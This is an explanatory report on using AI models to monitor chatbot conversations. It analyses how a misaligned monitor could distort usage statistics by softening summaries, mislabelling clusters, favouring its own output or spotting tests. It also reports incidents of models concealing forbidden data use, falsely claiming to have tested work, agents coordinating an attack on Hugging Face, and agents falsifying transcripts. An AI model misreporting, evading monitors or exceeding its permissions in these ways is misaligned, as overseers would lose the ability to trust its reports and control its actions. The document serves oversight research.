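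Shared blind spots are harder to deal with than jailbreaks. If Claude's training has taught it the wrong signs of a forged nursing licence, it will help a forger without any persuasion and then mistakenly report that nothing was wrong. Using a fresh copy of Claude won't help, since the mistake is in the weights. A small classifier trained on Claude's labels would probably inherit it. A model with different training, perhaps from another company, is a more promising check, but the developer would have to share users' conversations with that company or run its model on the developer's own servers. Open models such as gpt-oss-safeguard make the second option practical.

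Developers also have to monitor their own agents, which run longer and do more than chatbots, so a small model's limits are more serious. A long transcript may contain hundreds of ordinary commands and one that switches off an alarm. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI, in an October 2026 publication, described testing its monitors against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by advanced agents to evade or disable the monitors. These tests are more informative than measuring agreement with another classifier, because the researchers know what happened in each incident and can count what the monitor missed.

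A frontier model's better understanding has a drawback when the model is used as a monitor. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's view that its models may understand how the company oversees them better than researchers believe. A model that does the monitoring is especially well placed to learn what the monitor looks for, and one trained to assess its own conversations could learn that it will be the one assessing them.

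IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that Anthropic disclosed related risks to investors in October 2026, in the registration statement for its planned stock market listing. The company said that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour, and that AI systems assigned to assess other models had themselves misbehaved. Companies have legal reasons to list even unlikely risks in such a filing, but the last of these had already happened. A small classifier that returns a single score is much less likely to misbehave in this way, which is a reason to keep one running even where a frontier model detects more.

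## Could a misaligned monitoring model distort the developer's picture of usage?

Suppose users ask for help forging a nursing licence in 1,000 out of one million conversations. Misaligned worker models could make these requests look rarer or more innocent than they are, for example to keep the developer from tightening its safeguards, or to hide that the chatbot had helped the forgers. Analysts might not notice, because they mostly see what the models have written.

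### Where distortion could enter

The extractor could summarize a forger's request as "format a professional document", which is true but omits the forgery. The summary's embedding would then be close to those from ordinary job seekers' conversations, and k-means would put the conversation in a harmless cluster. The extractor could also rate the conversation 1 for concern instead of 4.

Later calls could distort the picture even if every summary is accurate. When naming clusters, the model could label a group of 100 summaries about forged licences "Format professional documents". When choosing parent categories, it could put a correctly named cluster under "Career advice", where an analyst looking for fraud might never open it.

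The table shows what it would take to hide 600 of the 1,000 requests if they fall into clusters of 100.

| Distortion | Calls that must go wrong | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Softened summary | 600 | The transcript |
| Lowered concern score | 600 | The transcript and any classifier flags |
| Bland cluster name | 6 | The summaries in the cluster |
| Misplaced parent category | 6 | The cluster's own name |

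A misaligned model could distort a late step of the pipeline in only a few calls, but the accurate text from earlier steps would still be there to check. A summary that plays down misuse is harder to discover, because analysts who study usage cannot open the transcript. Anthropic's safety staff can, but they start from clusters that look suspicious, so their review corrects for a model that exaggerates misuse but does little about one that plays it down.

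A lenient model could also weaken other safeguards. When Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers, they treated the model's concern scores as the truth. If a cluster had many flags but low scores, they counted the flags as probable false alarms. If the model underrated forgery, correct flags would look like false alarms, and the developer might then loosen an accurate classifier.

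### Error, bias and deliberate misreporting

If a summary makes a conversation look more harmless than it was, the developer cannot tell why from that summary alone. The model may have made an honest mistake, such as misreading slang or missing sarcasm, which could just as easily make the next conversation look worse than it was. It may have a systematic bias, which pushes many summaries in the same direction without any intent to mislead. Or it may be misreporting deliberately, writing something false because of its effect on the reader, in which case its reports should change with who it expects to read or check them.

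Researchers need many summaries to distinguish error from bias. They also need experiments that vary whether the model appears to be under observation, so that they can distinguish bias from deceit.

### How accurate Clio was in tests

Clio's own validation is the best evidence on unintentional error. People read 200 conversations and judged whether Clio had summarized each one accurately. Tamkin and colleagues report that 96% of the summaries were accurate, with 93% accuracy on 100 random conversations and 98% on 100 that safety systems had flagged. Most failures came from long conversations about several topics, where the summary left out some of the requests. It usually kept the more harmful ones, so this error tends to make misuse more visible.

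People also rated how concerning the same 200 conversations were, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the model's. That is strong agreement, but a rank correlation only compares the order of the scores. A model that rated everything one point too low would largely preserve that order. The measure suits Clio's purpose of comparing conversations, but it doesn't rule out the model being too lenient overall.

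Of the parent categories, 97% had accurate titles. Inaccurate names for clusters of flagged conversations were usually too generic about the type of harm, and a name that a model made vague on purpose would look the same as these errors.

In tests on invented conversations, Clio's accuracy fell from 94% on ordinary subjects to 84% on harmful ones. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness. Some of the 18 harmful categories also overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices, and the results don't show how much each cause contributed. But to the extent that Claude describes harmful requests vaguely because it was trained to avoid them, it distorts the developer's picture of the subjects that matter most to a safety team, even without any intention to deceive.

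### Models that judge their own work

A monitoring model often reads conversations in which a copy of itself wrote the replies. If it favours its own work, it may overlook that copy's mistakes, such as helping a forger.

Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge that scores its own answers highly may write better answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compared the judge's scores with independent "gold" judgments of the same answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) also controlled for quality and found self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that named Clio's clusters. Two older Claude models had almost none, and the small open model Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too harshly. The bias was only about 0.02 in score, but this was as large as the score difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

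*UDA* (2025) reports a much wider range, with models rating their own answers from 38% below to 90% above what other judges gave on a set of test questions called Arena Hard. A developer can't assume that its monitor is lenient towards itself, or assume a particular degree of leniency.

Self-preference may arise because models favour predictable text, and a model's own text is predictable to it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with judges that followed detailed grading criteria. On a coding benchmark, the judges favoured their own output even among the most predictable texts, with a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means no preference. The ratio was 1.88 for output the judge recognized as its own.

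In the experiments closest to monitoring, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models judge identical actions in different contexts. In the baseline condition, the model received a piece of code or a proposed action in a new conversation, as part of the user's message. In the other conditions, it judged the code or action in the same reply that had produced it, or in its next reply.

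In one task, the model repaired faults in real software, and automated tests determined whether the repairs worked. In the baseline condition, the working repair was rated above the faulty one in 99% of pairs. This fell to 92% when the model rated its own repair in the next reply and 89% when it did so in the same reply, mainly because it gave faulty repairs higher ratings than in the baseline. In another setting, models were five times as likely to approve code with a security flaw introduced by a prompt injection. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated its own leak of confidential documents 0 out of 10 for risk, though it had rated the same leak 9 or 10 in a new conversation. Shifts that large in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

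The bias depended on whether the code appeared in the model's own part of the conversation. Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference, typically less than half a point out of ten. Giving the model more room to reason did not reliably reduce the bias. The bias was often much weaker when another model had written the code, so a developer that tests its monitor on stored examples could miss the problem.

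Presenting the material in a new context largely avoids this bias, and Clio's extractor already works that way. Self-assessment is more prone to the bias because it questions a model within the same conversation. Khullar and colleagues caution that their tasks were simple and short, so the size of the effect in long agent runs is unknown.

Anthropic tests its models for a related bias by having them grade transcripts of bad behaviour, telling them in some runs that Claude wrote the transcript and in others that another company's model did. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 was more lenient when told that Claude was the author, which Anthropic calls a "collusion risk". Mythos 5 showed no significant bias. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a bias of less than 0.2 points out of ten for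 that model and a measurable bias for the small model Haiku 4.5. The Haiku result matters because small models do most of the reading in a pipeline like Clio.

However, these tests vary only the stated author, which made little difference in the experiments by Khullar and colleagues. A model could pass them and still be too lenient about its own actions within a conversation. All these studies also measure leniency towards models' output. They don't measure whether a monitor plays down what users do, which would matter more for statistics on forged licences.

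Khullar and colleagues also conclude from their results that copies of a model can appear to cover for one another without scheming. Evidence of such leniency would justify changing the monitor but would not prove that the model intended to deceive anyone.

### What developers report about deliberate misreporting

There is no documented case of a model deliberately distorting a developer's usage statistics. The evidence comes from models that misreport their own work and from tests of whether models can act unnoticed.

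The Mythos 5 system card reports that in tests on Anthropic's internal infrastructure, all the Claude models occasionally concealed that they had seen data they were not supposed to use. They admitted it less often when the instructions described using the data as cheating. The card also describes cases from the company's own work in which Claude falsely claimed to have tested something end to end, and tried to avoid a second review by passing off its code as a person's.

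When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its attack, one of the security incidents the company disclosed in July 2026, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers. A simple bias would not obviously produce this difference, although the answers were inconsistent and concerned a single incident. Anthropic found no attempts to conceal evidence in any of the incidents. It also conceded that its first report had relied too much on what Claude said it believed, so trusting a model's account had given the company a wrong picture of events for a time.

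Other tests measure whether a model can hide misbehavior when instructed to, not whether it would choose to. When Anthropic told Mythos 5 to complete a forbidden task secretly alongside an ordinary one, the model almost always tried. A monitor that could read its reasoning caught nearly every attempt, but some attempts succeeded when the monitor saw only the visible output. This is relevant to pipelines because an extractor that writes only two sentences gives an overseer very little to inspect.

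Evidence from ordinary use is more reassuring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, apparently to finish users' tasks. Anthropic found no long-term deception or evasion of oversight. But this finding depends on the monitoring, and public evidence of how well the monitoring resists attack is limited. In April, Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) to clarify that testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system.

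Anthropic has become somewhat less confident that the risk from misaligned actions is very low. It described the risk as "very low, but not fully negligible" in October 2025 and still rated it "very low" in June 2026. In September it raised the rating to "low", citing uncertainty after the security incidents. These ratings concern catastrophic harm and don't estimate the chance of distorted statistics.

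### Why a random check would probably miss it

Suppose the monitor mislabels 600 of the 1,000 requests for forged licences, so the developer counts only 400. The mislabelled requests make up 0.06% of the million conversations. If people check 200 random summaries against their transcripts, the chance that the sample includes even one of them is

\[
1-(1-0.0006)^{200} \approx 11\%.
\]

For a 95% chance, the sample would need

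\[
n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.0006)} \approx 5{,}000
\]

conversations. A sample that large would contain three of the mislabelled requests on average. It would also contain about 350 ordinary mistakes, if 7% of summaries are inaccurate, as they were for random conversations in Clio's validation. Reviewers would have to notice that three of some 350 errors concerned the same kind of forgery.

A targeted sample can be much smaller. For example, a search for phrases such as "licence number" might pick out 10,000 conversations, including 800 of the 1,000 forgery requests. If it finds the same share of the requests that the monitor mislabelled, it would pick out 480 of those. The table compares this with other ways to choose the sample.

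| Where reviewers look | Conversations | Mislabelled requests among them | Chance that a sample of 200 includes one | Sample for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000,000 | 600 | 11% | About 5,000 |
| Conversations the monitor labelled as forgery | 400 | 0 | 0% | Impossible |
| Results of the phrase search | 10,000 | 480 | Over 99.9% | About 60 |
| Selection by a tool with similar blind spots to the monitor's | 10,000 | 60 | 70% | About 500 |

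The search works well here because it finds requests the monitor missed, even though 92% of its results are harmless. Reviewers who check only the requests the monitor labelled as forgery would find every label correct and might conclude that the monitor was excellent.

### How identical copies could distort without coordinating

In a fixed pipeline, an extractor call has no information about what the other calls have written. If each call has a 1% chance of softening a forgery request, about ten of 1,000 such requests disappear from the count, which hardly changes the total. To hide 600, the calls must soften 60% of the requests, across different users, wordings and perhaps languages.

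A thousand human reviewers would be unlikely to distort the picture in the same way unless they conspired or shared a strong prejudice. Model calls can do so without communicating because they all use the same weights. A model that softens its description of one request for a forged licence will tend to do the same with the next, and a low temperature makes its answers more uniform still. An unintended bias such as evasiveness can be just as consistent, so a large, consistent distortion is not by itself evidence of a plan.

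Consistency also makes the distortion easier to detect. If the developer plants \(m\) forgery requests of its own, the chance that the monitor softens at least one is

\[
1-(1-p)^m.
\]

If the model distorts its report of each request with probability \(p = 0.6\), five planted requests have a 99% chance of catching the problem. With \(p = 0.01\), the chance is only 5%, but distortion that rare does little damage to the statistics.

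A model that could tell tests from real conversations could escape this trade-off by reporting accurately on the tests and distorting its reports on the real conversations. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 often shows signs of recognizing tests and doesn't always mention this in its written reasoning. The company also tested whether models could take an action at a chosen low rate, which might let them misbehave too rarely for a small test to catch. The models managed this only when the prompt supplied or suggested a source of randomness.

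A misaligned model would need to choose bland names consistently across only six calls to hide the requests at the labelling step. But the accurate summaries would remain on file, and a second labelling run with a different model could expose the bland names.

### Which checks exist

Human sampling is the best-documented check. Tamkin and colleagues checked thousands of cluster assignments by hand, in addition to the 200 summaries. Those checks covered the models that ran Clio in 2024, so a company that replaces its worker models has to repeat them. Larger samples would also require employees to read more private conversations, which Clio was designed to avoid.

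Clio's synthetic datasets are a documented form of planted test. Tamkin and colleagues ran them separately and do not describe mixing test conversations into ordinary runs, which would make the tests harder for a model to recognize. Having people write the conversations would also help, because a model may recognize text that another copy of itself wrote. A more basic limit is that planted tests can only check for things somebody has already thought of, such as forged nursing licences.

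Tamkin and colleagues do not report using a second model from another developer. At the price of Clio's original extractor, a second model could read one million conversations for about $450, so cost is not much of an obstacle. Suppose its labels differ from the monitor's on about 50,000 conversations, and it correctly identifies 480 of the 600 requests the monitor mislabelled. Reviewers would then have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 480 after checking about 310 disagreements. This takes more work than the phrase search, but it can also find misuse that has no telltale phrases.

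A second model from the same family would be a weaker check. *Play Favorites* found that some models favour output from their own family, and related models may share the same blind spots. Models from different companies may share some too, since they learn from much of the same public text.

The closest documented check is Clio's comparison with Anthropic's separate safety classifiers. It exposed weaknesses in the classifiers, which flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. The same comparison can expose a lenient monitor, as long as analysts don't assume the monitor is right whenever it disagrees with the classifiers.

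Outside investigators can provide another check. Anthropic has given METR wide access to transcripts and staff to investigate Anthropic's security incidents, initially for eight weeks. The investigation covers what the models did during those incidents, not the accuracy of Clio's statistics.

Signals that don't come from a language model are useful because a misaligned model can't reword them. Anthropic used such a signal when it scanned 481 million transcripts for network addresses. For the forged licences, a developer could look for bursts of new accounts, repeated identical messages or complaints from licensing boards. None of these would reliably catch a careful forger who works alone. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't suited to finding a single extreme case either.

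Simple counts can also reveal distortions that no model caused. The Next Web reports that the software setting that left Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers off for 133 million contractor chats also switched off logging. From May 2025 to April 2026, none of the contractor traffic that should have been flagged reached reviewers. Comparing the number of flags with the amount of traffic might have exposed the problem much sooner, without anyone reading a conversation.

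## Does monitoring access give AI systems an informational edge over people?

A person or system has an informational edge over others if it has useful facts that they lack. Reasoning can provide part of that edge, because a good analyst infers more than a poor one from the same public evidence. But reasoning alone can't settle a fact when the evidence fits more than one outcome. A secret agreement between two companies to merge is one such fact, and the nurse's diagnosis is another. In the attack on the copy of Clio, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly guessed half of the patients' diseases from five symptoms each. A better guesser might have named a few more, but if two diseases cause the same symptoms, it would have needed the patient's conversation to tell which one she had.

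Stored conversations may contain many facts that are not widely known, because people type them in to get help. The user who typed a fact already knows it, so any edge an AI system gains from reading it is over other people, including the developer's staff.

The store may also support conclusions that no user stated. Suppose one in 200 companies of a certain kind is about to announce a merger. At one of them, a lawyer asks a chatbot about filings with competition authorities, a payroll manager asks how to combine two pension schemes, and a press officer wants help with a joint announcement. If each question is ten times as common at companies that are about to merge, and the questions are otherwise unrelated, the odds multiply:

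\[
\frac{1}{199} \times 10 \times 10 \times 10 \approx 5.
\]

Odds of five to one correspond to a probability of about 83%. A reader who saw only one of the questions would estimate about 5%. Real clues from one company would overlap, so the true gain would be smaller, but a reader with all three conversations can still learn much more than three readers with one each.

### Four conditions

A monitoring model gains an edge from its access only under these conditions:

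- The facts reach a model, either because software places them in its input or because it fetches them.
- They remain available until they are useful.
- Separate pieces come together in one place, unless a single conversation gives everything away.
- Something can act on the result, for instance by using a tool, sending a message or influencing a decision.

A single system has to meet all the conditions to have an informational edge. An extractor gains nothing from a file it can't open, even if the file contains summaries the extractor wrote. The table applies the conditions to four arrangements.

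| Arrangement | Do facts reach a model? | Do they remain available? | Do pieces come together? | Who or what can act? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch pipeline such as Clio | Yes, one conversation per extractor call | In the developer's files, mostly without names | Only as short summaries | Staff who read the results | No edge for the models |
| Self-assessment | Yes, but the model has already read them as the chatbot | As a flag and a short explanation | No | Staff who review the flags | No edge beyond the conversation itself |
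| Investigator agent | Yes, and the agent chooses which | During the run, and longer if it keeps notes | Yes | The agent, as far as its tools allow | A real but temporary edge |
| Model later trained on the outputs | Only what the summaries and labels contain | In the weights, though seldom as single details | As general patterns | The model, wherever people deploy it | At most an edge on broad patterns |

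Self-assessment adds no facts. A chatbot with tools could misuse what a user has told it, but it could do so without any monitoring.

The investigator agent has an informational edge even if software logs everything it opens. A context window of one million tokens holds about 750,000 words, which would take a person about 52 hours to read at 240 words a minute. Until an employee has read the same material, only the agent has seen all of it together. There is no public evidence that a developer has given an agent this kind of access to consumers' conversations.

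Training and testing a new model usually take months, so by the time a model trained on monitoring outputs is ready, companies planning a merger have probably announced or abandoned it. A diagnosis stays sensitive for longer, but it would probably appear only once in the training data, and the model is unlikely to retain it. The model could learn how people in general use chatbots, but staff can read statistics on this in the pipeline's reports, and so can the public if the developer publishes them.

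### Reading a store without knowing what is in it

The merger example shows why a batch pipeline comes out so badly in the table. If a Clio run samples 1% of all conversations, the chance that it includes all three employees' questions is

\[
0.01^3 = 0.000001,
\]

or one in a million. If it did include them, three separate extractor calls would read them. Each call would have a single weak clue, write its two sentences and end.

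The summaries would not connect the clues either. The extractor is instructed to leave out the company's name, the main thing the three conversations share. K-means would then probably group one summary with other questions about competition law, one with payroll and one with press releases. Further up the hierarchy, each model call covers more conversations but includes little detail about each one.

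When monitoring covers all traffic, sampling is no longer an obstacle. Self-assessment and live classifiers would process all three conversations, but still one at a time.

People receive the lasting output of a batch run. Analysts can read the cluster names, compare them with last month's and ask for another run, and safety staff can trace a suspicious cluster back to its accounts, none of which the worker models can do. An analyst who has read the results has more information about the stored conversations as a whole than any single model call had access to, so long as the summaries are honest.

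### Text that models may read and employees may not

The best argument that AI systems gain an edge is that developers' privacy rules increasingly keep people from reading text that models still process. OpenAI has said it is developing security features to keep users' data private "even from OpenAI employees". Automated systems would still monitor for serious misuse, and the company might pass the most critical cases, such as threats to someone's life, to human reviewers.

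This is still mostly a plan for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, though OpenAI has gone further for some business customers. People other than the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers carry out manual safety checks, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*.

Some customers use OpenAI's API with Zero Data Retention, which means OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. OpenAI's older safety systems for these customers judged each interaction separately. On 19 August, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an addition called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI wants it to catch people who repeatedly probe the safeguards, coordinate several accounts or disguise a threat as routine research, as well as agents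 that carry on after a user has told them to stop.

The arrangement works like this:

1. The customer's content stays on servers that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store it on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer has.
2. Automated systems analyse related interactions together.
3. If they find a risk, OpenAI's staff see the category and severity of the alert but none of the content.
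4. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate it in its own records. It can also choose to share material with OpenAI, for instance to appeal.

OpenAI's one exception is for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report such material. The Russian technology site iXBT reports that the rollout began in September. It does not include consumer plans.

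The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* relays an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in another conversation, about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Houze said each question could be ordinary research, but together they may show an attempted cyberattack.

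Her example has the same structure as the merger. Suppose one user in 10,000 is planning an attack, and each of the three topics is 20 times as common among attackers. One topic raises the probability to about 0.2%. All three raise it to

\[
\frac{20^3}{20^3 + 9{,}999} \approx 44\%,
\]

which is high enough to justify an alert, although most of the people flagged would be innocent. The true figure would probably be lower, since security professionals also ask about all three topics.

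The automated system therefore holds information about this user that OpenAI's employees are not allowed to check. If an alert gives one of 20 categories and one of four severity levels, it conveys at most \(\log_2 80 \approx 6.3\) bits, while the conversations behind it may run to thousands of words. Judged by the conditions above, the system receives facts and combines them, but its power to act seems narrow because its known output to OpenAI is the alert, and OpenAI decides whether to enforce its rules.

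The customer's staff can still read everything, so the system has no informational edge over them. But their access is little help if the customer is the one misusing the model. A customer who is wrongly flagged has good reason to show OpenAI the evidence, but if the system misses real misuse, only the customer's staff could point out the mistake, and they benefit from it.

### What OpenAI left out of the announcement

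The design of Private Safety Processing determines how much of an edge it could create, and OpenAI's August announcement doesn't give:

- the model or other software that reads the content, and whether it reads the full text or a condensed form
- what the system keeps between interactions, and for how long
- what makes interactions "related", and whether the system can compare those of different customers
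- the number of alert categories and severity levels
- the rate of false alarms and missed cases

OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September. The Indian Express noted in August that the company had said little about how it would handle false positives, except that customers could investigate and appeal.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at the consultancy Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it remembers something over time. He considers OpenAI's design entirely feasible, since the security industry has long worked with signals derived from data, but expects verification to be the hard part. "Zero retention" here means that OpenAI keeps no readable copy. The customer may have one, and the monitoring system may keep some condensed record.

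An informational edge depends most on whether the system compares data from different customers. If it runs separately inside each customer's storage, it could connect the lawyer's question with the payroll manager's when both use their employer's account, but it could not connect either one with questions from the other company in the merger or the bank financing it. OpenAI's aim of detecting coordination across accounts suggests some wider comparison, but those accounts could all belong to one customer, or the system could compare alerts without comparing text.

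OpenAI's central privacy claim is that the system traces patterns across interactions without anyone at the company reading them. Outsiders can't confirm this from what OpenAI published in August, as The Next Web observed.

### Could separate instances pool what they read?

If the calls that read the three merger questions could share information, they could together reach the conclusion that none reaches alone. An extractor cannot do this, because it can write only its answer and its call ends before anything could reply. The attack on the copy of Clio got planted text through the extractor to the labelling model, so a misaligned extractor might be able to pass a message forward in its summary. The message would travel one way, to whichever labelling call received that summary, and would not reach any other extractor.

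Agents that use tools, by contrast, can run for hours, save files and use services shared with other agents, so one agent can leave something for another to find. This happened on a large scale at OpenAI in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises, with access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI did not pay them, but it could redact non-public information. They say they disclosed any redactions that were important to their conclusions.

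OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. It accidentally gave some of them impossible tasks, and these agents were usually the ones that looked for ways to cheat and noticed that others were running at the same time. On the evening of 8 July, one agent set up a message board, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were using it. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

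The agents divided up the work, and one of them sent out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own tasks so that the others could learn from the results. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. This is direct evidence that separate instances can gain from combining their findings.

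However, the agents were taking a test, not monitoring users. They were mainly trying to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face. A misaligned monitoring model might also find facts about its overseers more useful than a stranger's merger plans.

Pooling also spread the belief among many agents that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had reached their answers. The investigators say it didn't, but because of this belief, at least 20% of the agents they studied expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale. A thousand agents can therefore share the same mistake, and falsified transcripts weaken the main way people could later find out what an investigator agent had read.

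Anthropic found nothing comparable in its own four security incidents. In each, Claude instances worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours and did not try to coordinate. These incidents provide little evidence of what the instances would have done if they had come across a message board.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave her personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, where she called the OpenAI incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one. Her concern applies much more to investigator agents than to batch workers. Suppose a developer splits the store evenly among ten investigator agents so that none can assemble a full profile of the nurse. If all ten can write to the same notes folder, the split does little to protect her.

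### Who has the edge, the model or the company?

The company that owns the stored conversations meets all four conditions better than most of its models do. It keeps them for weeks or years, can link them to accounts, can run as many searches as it likes, and has staff and money to act on the results. A dishonest executive could use the three questions about the merger to trade shares, or read a rival's product plans if the rival's employees had discussed them with the chatbot. Neither requires a model to have aims of its own. Contracts, access logs and retention limits exist largely to restrain people from such misuse.

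Safeguards that limit a company's informational edge do not necessarily limit its model's. Anthropic's 30-day storage rule lets a few reviewers open conversations. OpenAI's design keeps its employees from reading conversations, but automated systems still read them. Gogia describes the disagreement as one about evidence. Anthropic wants enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants the customer to hold the evidence and the provider to hold the alert. He says both companies rely on automated signals but differ in what their employees can look at afterwards.

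OpenAI is now extending this separation from stored text to text in use. In November 2026, it began testing a service called Private Inference with a few business customers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). The service processes prompts and answers on isolated hardware that is meant to prevent even OpenAI's engineers from reading them. Faisal's headline claim that the models can work on data "without seeing it" is misleading, because a language model has to process the readable text to answer a question about it, even when staff cannot read that text.

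The same hardware could also restrict the model. It can produce an attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software is running inside, which a customer can check before sending anything. If that software lets the monitor output only alerts from a fixed list, the monitor can read the merger documents but has almost no way to use them. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk from OpenAI, Tetali argues that such technologies can improve safety and privacy together, though people often assume a trade-off. But they limit the monitor's edge only if the attestation covers the monitor as well as the chatbot, and if someone outside the company examines the attested software.

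A company can also own a store of transcripts without anyone there knowing what is in it. Even the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, who had permission to read the transcripts, could not get through them all by hand. OpenAI gave them unusually high usage limits so that they could analyse the transcripts quickly, and they sorted the agents' messages with an automated classifier. The classifier was so unreliable at separating two kinds of cheating that they merged the categories. People in this position have the legal right to everything in the store, but in practice they learn most of what it contains from a model's output.

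A model gains the company's informational edge when the company gives an agent lasting access to the stored conversations, a place to keep notes, and tools that reach outside. If a developer gave an agent as much freedom with customers' conversations as Anthropic gave Mythos 5 with its internal messages, the agent could connect the conversations of the lawyer, the payroll manager and the press officer in a few searches, possibly before anyone at the developer thought to ask about a merger.
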